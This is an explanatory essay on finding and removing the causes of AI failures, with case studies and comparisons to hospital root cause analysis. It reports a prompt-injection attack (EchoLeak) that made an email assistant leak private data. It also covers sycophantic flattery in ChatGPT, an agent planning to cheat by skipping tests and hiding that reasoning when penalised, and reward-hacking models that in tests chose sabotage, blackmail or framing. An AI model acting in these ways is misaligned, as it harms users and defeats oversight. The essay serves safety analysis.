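### What counts as a cause

A suspected fault counts as a cause if changing it, with everything else held fixed, changes how often the failure happens. In symbols:

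effect = F(fault present, rest) − F(fault absent, rest)

Here F is the failure rate, and "rest" stands for all other conditions, which must be the same in both terms. Until someone makes this comparison, a plausible explanation that fits the timing is only a hypothesis.

The pedestrian detector has two rival explanations for the children it misses: the training images show too few children, or the network handles small figures badly. Engineers could test both by training four networks. They would film every scene with a sharper camera and shrink copies of the images to imitate the standard one. They would also keep the training sets the same size, since otherwise any improvement might come from having more images of any kind. Here are invented results:

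| Training images | Children missed, standard camera | Children missed, sharper camera |
|---|---|---|
| Few children | 20% | 10% |
| More children | 18% | 6% |

In this example both explanations are right, but the camera matters more. More images of children lower the miss rate by 2 percentage points with the standard camera and by 4 with the sharper one. The engineers would have to repeat each training run several times, because the miss rates of two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points can differ by a percentage point or two.

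This test can miss a real cause. If either of two faults is enough to produce a failure, repairing only one does not prevent it, and engineers who test them separately may rule out both.

Comparing a model's behavior with and without a suspected cause is easy when that cause is a line of text. In spring 2026 Anthropic investigated complaints that Claude Code, its programming agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how engineers removed lines from the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every request, and measured the effect of each. One instruction limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer. Anthropic removed it after one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, though weeks of earlier tests on a narrower set of tasks had found no loss. If the suspected cause had been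 part of the training data, the same comparison would have required retraining a model.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff could see the problem by Sunday 27 April. They changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

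Restoring the old version stopped the behaviour, so something in the update was responsible, but it was harder to find out which part. OpenAI first said, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account lists several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. The update also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

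OpenAI calls this an "early assessment" and reports no experiment that separates the changes. Testing every combination of three changes would have meant training up to eight versions of the model, and the update contained more than three changes.

The reasons testing missed the problem are clearer. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model because of those users' reactions. Users' approval was therefore both a suspected cause of the fault and the reason for believing the model was ready, which makes it a common cause, like the images used to train two detectors.

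OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a release over bad behaviour even if users liked the model. It could fix this fault in its process without knowing which training change caused the sycophancy.

### Three bugs at the same time

In August 2025 users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three separate faults in the software that runs the models:

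| Symptom | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Worse answers, often repeatedly for the same user | Short requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Correct the routing |
| Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | A wrong setting gave unlikely words a high probability | Undo the change |
| The most likely next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | A compiler bug affected a shortcut for finding likely words | Use an exact method instead |

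The first bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. By then the other two bugs were also present. Each produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints looked like random variation.

The third bug shows how one real cause can hide another. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the most likely word sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. They later found that parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so the parts could rank different words as most likely. In late August they corrected this mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. But the shortcut could lose the same word for a different reason, and the workaround had been hiding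 that problem too.

Engineers eventually wrote a short program that gave wrong results on Google's TPU chips and correct results on ordinary processors. This comes close to proof, since only the machine differed. They never reproduced the bug on one of the models, Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too, which is reasonable when removing an unproven cause takes almost no effort.

Anthropic says its tests missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the scores hardly changed. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. In early August, misrouting was also too rare to detect easily. If engineers had sent 300 test questions through the live service then, only two or three would have reached the wrong servers.

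### Where the goblins came from

Those bugs were in conventional software, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a learned habit in ChatGPT back to the model's training. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. No evaluation score fell, and a single "goblin" in a metaphor did no harm, so the usual tests had nothing to detect. Staff counted the word only because a safety researcher had noticed a few uses and asked them to include it in a check of verbal tics.

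The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and staff looked at where the goblins appeared. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblins. Its rate of goblins per response was about 78 times the rate in all other responses. The training for this personality was an obvious possible cause, but so was its system prompt, which included an instruction to be playful.

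Staff then compared answers the model had written to the same tasks during training, some with goblins or gremlins and some without. The reward that encouraged the Nerdy style scored the answers with these creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The comparison controls for the task, but the answers with creatures may also have been more playful in other ways.

The prompt could not fully explain the goblins, because mentions of them also increased during training in answers written without it, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, and later training used the model's own answers as examples to imitate. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further investigation found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

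OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. This is evidence that the prompt played a role, but it provides little evidence about the reward because GPT-5.4 had already finished training. GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them in Codex, its programming tool.

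OpenAI doesn't report training the same model with and without the reward, which would be the most direct test. Still, the evidence is much better than for sycophancy because several different checks point to the same reward. Goblins were also easy to trace because a program can count a word, whereas people have to judge each answer for flattery before anyone can compare two versions of a model.

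### Counting causes across many failures

Companies choose which investigations to publish, so a few post-mortems can't show how often investigators find a cause. Larger studies collect hundreds of failures, but most rely on weaker evidence for each failure.

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* examined 385 faults, sampled from 13,602 resolved bug reports and code changes in 40 projects. The largest group of root causes, at 28%, was mismatched data formats, as when a language model returns text that the next program can't read. Changes in outside software made up 22%, problems in keeping track of the agent's state 14%, and changes in the model providers' interfaces 12%. (These shares leave out 24 faults that don't appear in the table of causes.)

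Some symptoms indicated their causes much more reliably than others. Of 28 failures to install a required piece of software, 26 came from changes in outside software. Of 24 cases in which an agent behaved strangely, only 12 shared a cause, which was how the agent tracked its state. According to the study, such patterns don't establish causality. A developer's repair is better evidence, since the failure should stop once the repair is in place. But the sample consists of closed reports and accepted repairs, and the researchers removed reports that nobody could reproduce. The sample therefore leaves out many of the failures that people couldn't trace.

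The same symptom can also have different causes. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a failed call to an outside tool. The repair differs depending on whether the agent supplied a wrong value, the tool was unavailable, or the tool returned a garbled answer that the agent failed to check.

Li and colleagues classified 1,196 failures from GitHub, a site where developers share code and discuss bugs. They attributed 51.7% to the agent's behaviour, 47.5% to outside conditions and 0.8% to both. The last figure is a poor measure of how rarely causes combine, because a language model had split each report into steps with a single fault each before anyone assigned a cause. Most of the reports that contained a failure yielded more than one. An accident with several necessary causes, the kind Cook describes, would have counted as several failures.

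Annotators agreed fairly well, but far from completely, on who or what was responsible for the failures. When a second person independently classified 150 of them, the kappa was 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In the pilot, before the researchers clarified their rules, kappa was only 0.3 to 0.4.

How common each cause appears also depends on where researchers look. Failures of outside tools made up 26.3% of the GitHub cases but only 2.8% of 397 cases from academic papers, while bad planning rose from 0.7% of the GitHub cases to 8.1% of those from papers. Developers probably report a broken connection to a tool more readily than a poor plan, because the broken connection produces an error message.

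For failures at work, De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues put most of the blame on design. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026), they attribute 179 of 214 workplace incidents to systems whose traits differed from what workers wanted, such as an imaginative system where a lawyer needed a practical one. These incidents involved 378 uses of AI for a particular task, and the paper attributes 73.6% of them to developers. (Its own counts, 293 of 378, give 77.5%.)

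The method can't support such a precise division of blame. The researchers gave news reports to GPT-5, an OpenAI model, and asked whether the incident would still have happened if the system had had the opposite trait. This is the right kind of question, but nobody tested the answers by changing a system. The question can also contain its own answer. If a legal tool invents court cases, a tool that cited only real ones would obviously have avoided the problem, but a developer still wouldn't know what to repair. Two researchers agreed closely with the model's answers, but they relied on the same news reports.

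The evidence about developers is weaker still. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues asked 197 American developers which traits they would prefer for each task, and blamed developers when those preferences differed from the workers'. The people who built the failed systems may have had different preferences from the developers surveyed, or their managers may have overruled them, so the study doesn't establish that developers caused three-quarters of the failures. It is still a useful source of candidate risks for a register, such as a recruitment system that decides quickly without giving reasons.

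### The records that investigators need

Investigators outside a company usually have to work without its training data, logs or earlier versions of the model. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out three kinds of factor that they should consider and the records that would test each. System factors are faults in how developers built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information that the agent meets in use. Cognitive errors are breakdowns in how it observes, understands, decides or acts. (The term describes behaviour and doesn't assume that an agent thinks as a person does.)

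They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions and make the assistant reveal private data. Public notices describe the attack but leave out much of what an investigator would need:

| Factor | What probably contributed | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The software around the model didn't filter out the hidden instructions or stop the private data from leaving | Design documents, and a log of changes to the defences |
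| Contextual | The attacker's email was in an inbox that the assistant could read | The email, and a log of what the assistant retrieved |
| Cognitive error | The model took the hidden text for a user's request, or recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway | The full input, the model's written reasoning and its output |

The two possibilities in the last row require different training, and the public evidence fits both. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but outsiders can't tell whether the fix removed the cause or only blocked this version of the attack.

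Ezell and colleagues recommend that every incident report give the exact model version and the tools the agent could use. Developers should keep the more sensitive records, including complete logs, and give investigators access on request. Investigators may also need access to the same model version with the same settings. They could then rerun the incident and change one thing at a time, such as by removing a sentence from the email.

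These records may not exist for long. At the time of the paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a rule violation. Some business customers had agreements that the company would store nothing. Someone who discovered a leak after six weeks might find the logs already deleted.

Many failures never set off an alarm. Yan and colleagues (2025) studied incidents in cloud services that run generative AI and found that people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites this result in its review of how organisations define, detect, report and analyse incidents, and concludes that the biggest gap is the lack of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting. There is also no widely used system for recording near misses with AI, which could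 reveal a fault before it hurts anyone.

The forms differ in how they ask about causes. The European Commission's template starts with open questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definite root cause to a final report. The OECD's framework uses categories from the start, such as human error or a failure in the data. Sidhu and colleagues reach no conclusion about which approach works better. Early categories make reports easier to compare, but they also pressure people to name a cause before anyone has tested it. One classification system that Sidhu and colleagues review partly addresses this by marking each label as "known" or "potential".

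### How far learned behaviour can be traced

A sceptic could accept all these cases and still doubt that root-cause management suits AI. The best-proven causes were a line in a prompt and bugs in conventional software, which engineers could change and test within days. For sycophancy, the more serious of the two learned behaviours, the company with the best access to the evidence has offered only a hypothesis. Outsiders have less evidence, and it often fits several explanations.

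Methods for tracing learned behaviour answer part of this objection. The reward audit used in the goblin investigation works when staff have saved the answers the model gave during training and can describe the behaviour precisely enough to search for it. Data attribution estimates how a model's behaviour would change without particular training examples. Retraining the model without them would test this directly, but no developer can do that for billions of examples, so researchers use approximations and can check only a few of the estimates by retraining.

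Other researchers look inside the network for features, patterns of activity that correspond to a concept such as flattery. They can strengthen or suppress a feature while the model is answering. If suppressing the flattery feature makes the model flatter less, the feature is part of the mechanism, but the researchers still have to find out which training data or reward produced it.

A model's written reasoning can also help investigators trace a failure. Ezell and colleagues cite 2025 work by Baker and colleagues in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning revealed a plan to cheat in an evaluation by skipping tests of its code. Baker and colleagues also found that penalising a model for such reasoning can teach it to hide the behaviour. Written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the answer, so investigators should treat it as evidence to be checked by experiment.

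Developers can therefore trace some learned behaviour, and the effort is justified when failures are serious or frequent. A company that builds on somebody else's model can't retrain it, but it can test everything it has added. In the case of the chatbot that leaks addresses, the company suspects that either the model memorised them in training or the chatbot looks up the wrong customer's record. It can switch off the lookup, clear any earlier records from the conversation and repeat the same questions many times. If the chatbot still reveals real addresses, the model has probably memorised them, and the company will need its output filter until the supplier provides a better model. If the leaks stop, the fault is in the lookup, and the company's own engineers can repair it.

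## Whether removing causes prevents more harm

A team that has found a cause of harm still has to decide whether removing that cause is the best use of its money. That depends mainly on how much of the harm the cause produces.

### One repair against three controls

Suppose a hospital uses a model that helps doctors read scans, and some of the scans it learned from had wrong labels. The hospital's register has three rows. For the same budget, the hospital can either correct the labels or add one control to each row, such as a second doctor who checks scans that the model calls clear. All the figures are invented:

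| Register row | Expected yearly loss | Part due to bad labels | Loss prevented by correcting labels | Loss prevented by a control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed diagnosis | 10 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Unnecessary treatment | 6 | 3 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Delayed treatment | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Total | 20 | 9 | 7.2 | 6.0 |

The total loss is 20 a year, in whatever unit the hospital uses for harm, and bad labels cause 9 of it. We assume that correcting the labels prevents 80% of that 9, or 7.2, because some errors will remain. The controls apply to the full 20, from all causes, but each prevents only 30% of the loss in its row. Together they prevent 6.0, so correcting the labels prevents 1.2 more.

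The hospital is unlikely to be confident that bad labels cause a loss of 9. If the loss is *L*, correcting the labels prevents 0.8*L*, which is more than the 6.0 the controls prevent only when *L* is above 6.0 / 0.8 = 7.5. If the team thinks *L* is either 9 or 3, correcting the labels would prevent either 7.2 or 2.4, and the team would have to be more than 75% sure that *L* is 9 to prefer correction. A less confident team could first correct a sample of the labels and compare two trained models, as the Siemens researchers proposed for the railway.

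A register can also hide the better choice. The person who owns "missed diagnosis" could spend the whole budget on correcting the labels and prevent 4.0, or spend a third of it on the control and prevent 3.0, and would reasonably choose the control. The other two owners would do the same. Correcting the labels looks better only when somebody adds up the rows, just as better training data looks more valuable once engineers notice that two detectors share it.

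Doing both costs twice as much and prevents a loss of about 11.0. Correcting the labels prevents 7.2 and leaves 12.8, and the controls prevent 30% of that, or 3.8. Adding 7.2 and 6.0 to get 13.2 would count some injuries twice, because either measure alone would have prevented them. The 11.0 estimate assumes that the controls work equally well on every kind of error. If they mostly catch mistakes that come from bad labels, the total will be lower.

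If the controls start at once but relabeling and retraining take six months, correcting the labels takes three years to prevent as much total harm as the controls. The hospital might replace the model before then, although it could use the corrected labels to train the next one.

### A better label for health needs

American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a widely used one and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The fault was in the label, the quantity the algorithm learned to predict, which was health care costs as a stand-in for illness. Less money is spent on Black patients because access to care is unequal.

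Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that remedying the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures show the size of the problem, not the measured effect of changing what the algorithm predicts. The researchers retrained the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%, according to the trade publication HealthExec.

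This is good evidence that the label was a cause of the bias, because changing what the algorithm predicted removed most of it. It is weaker evidence about harm, because the 84% describes the algorithm's predictions and doesn't show how many patients stayed healthier. The new label also leaves unequal access to care unchanged.

An outcome control, such as health systems reserving places for Black patients, would have been cruder here because it would have changed the percentages without showing doctors who was sickest. But attention to outcomes helped expose the fault. Cost looked like a good stand-in for health by some measures of accuracy, and the researchers found the problem when they compared how sick patients in each group were.

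### Taking dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Language models learn from huge collections of text, which include facts that could help someone make a biological weapon. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing the documents that contain such facts before training would keep a model from learning them. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

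Software flagged documents that contained at least two terms, such as "pathogen", from a list. The strict filter discarded every flagged document, removing about 8% of documents in the main training stage and 9% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and kept the harmless ones, so only 5% of that stage's documents were removed. The review used less than 1% of the computing power that training required.

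The researchers then tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous biology. When the models had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

The most striking result was how well the filtered models resisted tampering. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, and several hundred steps or fewer usually undo the safeguards that developers add after the main training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

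Filtering the training data didn't stop a model from using facts supplied in the prompt. When the researchers put the summary of a biology paper before each question, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, a safeguard applied later, did prevent this, so the two methods covered different attacks. An attacker who combined further training with supplied text still defeated every defence, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

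Ten thousand steps is little protection in absolute terms, since the attack took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text may be harder for an attacker to get. The biology collection they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, though that sum also covered other subjects and the test questions. The researchers tested small models that were behind the best of their time, and they measured knowledge rather than attempts to build a weapon. The experiment therefore shows that removing a cause can remove a capability, but it doesn't show how much harm this would prevent.

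Filtering training data also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and sometimes got models that were easier to trick into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be rude or obey a harmful request without precise knowledge. They also tried to lower the filtered models' scores further by adding documents with false biology, but the scores often rose.

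### Stopping reward hacking from spreading

Reward hacking means earning a reward in training without doing the intended task. For example, a model might write a program that quits before any test can run, so no test fails. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned such tricks could go on to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging safety research.

In experiments, telling models in their training instructions that reward hacking was acceptable prevented them from becoming broadly misaligned, although they still learned to hack. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. One explanation is that the instructions make hacking something a well-behaved assistant might plausibly do, so the model doesn't learn a general habit of bad behaviour from it.

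In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested the idea independently on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. They trained five models under each set of instructions, using 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Their misalignment score averaged ten measures, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the rules. Models that learned to hack without inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Inoculated models also learned to hack, but their scores stayed close to those of models that did not learn to hack.

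Jose and Stastny's comparison also included training with the loopholes closed, which removes the root cause. Inoculation leaves the loopholes open and limits what the model learns from them. On a bow-tie diagram it would be a control rather than a removal of the root cause, even though engineers apply it during training. Developers should close the loopholes they know about, but they can't expect to find them all.

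The exact wording of the instruction matters. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), one of the papers that introduced the method, tested it on models that learn from fixed examples. In one test, the examples were meant to teach a model mathematics but also taught it to agree with users too readily. An instruction to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced this habit, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective.

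Jose and Stastny also tried giving a model the same message before the training that teaches it to hack. They wrote about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws, and trained the model on them. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when testers argued against it. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than with no inoculation. A team that checked only whether the model had absorbed the message would have concluded that the method worked.

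Results on other models are less encouraging. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) studied two other families of open-weight models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models readily learned to hack but became misaligned only inconsistently, and according to Jose and Stastny, inoculation brought no measurable benefit. This may be weak evidence about the method, since Golechha and colleagues agreed in a discussion that low rates of misalignment and wide error bars made the results hard to interpret.

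Inoculation can also hide a problem instead of removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but could misbehave when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if the prompt meant the opposite. The effect was weaker but persisted when the models learned from their own answers or from examples that included reasoning, conditions closer to how Anthropic has used the method in its own training.

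Diluting bad data has the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues mixed code containing security flaws with ordinary helpful conversations and trained two OpenAI models on the mixtures. They then asked general questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer like a piece of code:

| Model | Flawed code in the mixture | Misaligned answers without the code format | Misaligned answers with the code format |
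|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Training on a mixture with only 5% flawed code still produced some misaligned answers in the code format. A team that kept adding good data until the model passed the standard test could mark the cause as removed while it was still affecting the model. To avoid this, the team should also test the model with prompts that resemble the bad data.

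### What hospitals learned from root cause analysis

Hospitals have been looking for causes for much longer. Since 1997, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required a root cause analysis after the most serious events. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 302 analyses that one large American teaching hospital carried out between 2001 and 2008. Only 106 proposed any solutions.

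The most common solution was training (20%), followed by process changes (19.6%) and reminders of an existing policy (15.2%). The paper's abstract gives a total of 731 solutions, but its results section gives 499, which fits the reported average of 4.7 per analysis. In one case, a surgical team had left a sponge inside a patient. The investigators concluded that the hospital's sponge-counting policy was effective and that human error had contributed, so they proposed re-emphasising the policy at staff meetings. Surgical teams continued to leave objects in patients during the study period, despite an analysis of each case.

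The study had no comparison hospital, so the analyses may have prevented some events even though others recurred. But many of the solutions look unlikely to work. A reminder, for example, depends on people's memory, which had often failed in the first place.

*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a hospital where a patient received the wrong lens in a cataract operation. Investigators found that staff had brought two lenses into the operating room and that the double check had failed. The hospital responded with a new protocol, training, better documentation and a poster. A year later another patient received the wrong lens, this time chosen by the surgeon. The investigators had found a cause the hospital could remove, the second lens in the room, but none of the actions the paper lists would have kept a second lens out.

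The paper argues more broadly that hospitals copied the method from industries such as aviation without the conditions that make it work there. Staff usually investigate their own hospital, often under a deadline and without specialist training, and may settle on a cause that suits everybody. Some causes also lie with equipment or drug suppliers that a hospital can't control. Similarly, a company that builds on another developer's model can't change that model's training data.

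Hospitals don't carry out every action they agree on either. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that between 45% and 70% are carried out. If the hospital with the badly labelled scans had the same chance of finishing its repair, the expected benefit would fall from 7.2 to between 3.2 and 5.0, below the 6.0 from controls that were certain to go ahead. Controls can also go unimplemented, and if that happened equally often, correcting the labels would still have the larger expected benefit. The hospital should therefore compare how likely it is to complete each option as well as how well each would work.

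Defenders of root cause analysis think hospitals should improve it rather than abandon it. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015) adds "actions" to the method's name. James Bagian, who co-chaired the panel behind it, told Fierce Healthcare that without real actions the effort was "essentially a waste of everyone's time".

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Patient Safety Essentials Toolkit* ranks actions by strength and recommends at least one strong or intermediate action for every analysis. One example is replacing a hospital's revolving doors with powered sliding or swinging doors to reduce patient falls. Training, new policies, warnings and double checks rank lower. By that standard, the new protocol, training and poster introduced after the wrong-lens error were all weak actions. A rule allowing only one lens might have been weak too, unless something physically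 enforced it.

The reply is persuasive but largely untested. Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2018), in *Root Cause Analysis Gone Wrong*, point out that nobody had properly evaluated this kind of ranking in health care. Kellogg and colleagues' label of "weaker" is therefore based on experience in other industries and expert judgement, not on measurements showing fewer injuries after stronger actions.

A campaign against MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, is a more hopeful case. *Preventing healthcare-associated MRSA bacteremia* describes the United Kingdom's successful effort to reduce MRSA. A central part of that effort was a required root cause analysis for each MRSA bloodstream infection that a patient caught in hospital. These infections are similar and easy to count, which should help investigators see patterns and check whether their actions work. But the effort included other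 measures, so we can't tell from its success how much the analyses contributed. When a hospital tried to copy the approach in 2010, the attempt failed at first because front-line staff did not take responsibility for the analyses. They went ahead only after the infection control team took charge.

An AI team can rank its own repairs the same way. In the railway detector example, annotators stopped marking track at shadows. Adding a line to the labelling guidelines is a weak action. A stronger one would be to have the labelling software block saving when the marked track has a gap, if the software can detect such gaps reliably.

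### When a useful ability is also the cause

Root cause analysis works least well when an event depends on a person's choices. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of investigations in mental health services, cites evidence that investigators there rarely find root causes and that the method is poorly suited to rare and complex events such as suicide. Developers of general-purpose AI face a similar limit when someone chooses to do harm with a model that is working properly.

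A model that can help a customer write to a bank can also help a fraudster write a letter that appears to come from a bank. This misuse doesn't result from a wrong label or broken reward that a developer could correct. The developer could remove the model's ability to write formal letters, but then every user would lose it, and the fraudster would still intend to commit fraud.

Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests for help with some task, and 100 of them come from people who intend harm. Removing the model's ability to do the task stops all 100 but also blocks the 999,900 harmless requests. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others stops 90 harmful requests and refuses 9,999 harmless ones. That is about 111 harmless requests refused for each harmful one stopped, but the model can still help with 99% of the harmless requests.

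Efforts to prevent harm from misuse therefore have to rely more on controls on outcomes. Developers can screen requests, suspend accounts and limit what a model may do with outside tools. The capability thresholds in their safety frameworks help them decide when they need stronger safeguards. Other organisations can also act, as when a bank delays unusual transfers, which protects its customers whether a person or a model wrote a fraudulent letter.

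These controls depend on someone anticipating the misuse. Ziosi and colleagues argue that developers should consider foreseeable misuse when they first decide what their risk management will cover. They add that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

There is still a good case for filtering training data. Few people need detailed knowledge of how viruses spread, and a chatbot that answers questions about customer orders would work just as well without it. But the same filter would make a model much less useful to vaccine researchers. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that discarding so much text may have effects that standard tests don't show.

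The case for removing causes is strongest for open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch how people use it and improve the filters after an attack. Once people have downloaded a model, they can remove its filters, and the developer can't recall the copies. That leaves what the model learns in training, before release, as one of the few things the developer can control.

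For models that stay on a company's own computers, controlling access to dangerous knowledge may be better than removing it altogether. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model without the dangerous material and keeping that material in a separate database, which the model can consult only for trusted users. Filtered models can still use text they are given, which is a weakness when an attacker supplies the text but would be useful here. A vaccine researcher could get a full answer, while an anonymous user could not.

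Limiting access to trusted users comes closer to addressing the cause of misuse, because access then depends on who is asking. But a trusted user can turn hostile or lose a password, so the company would still have to monitor what people with access do.
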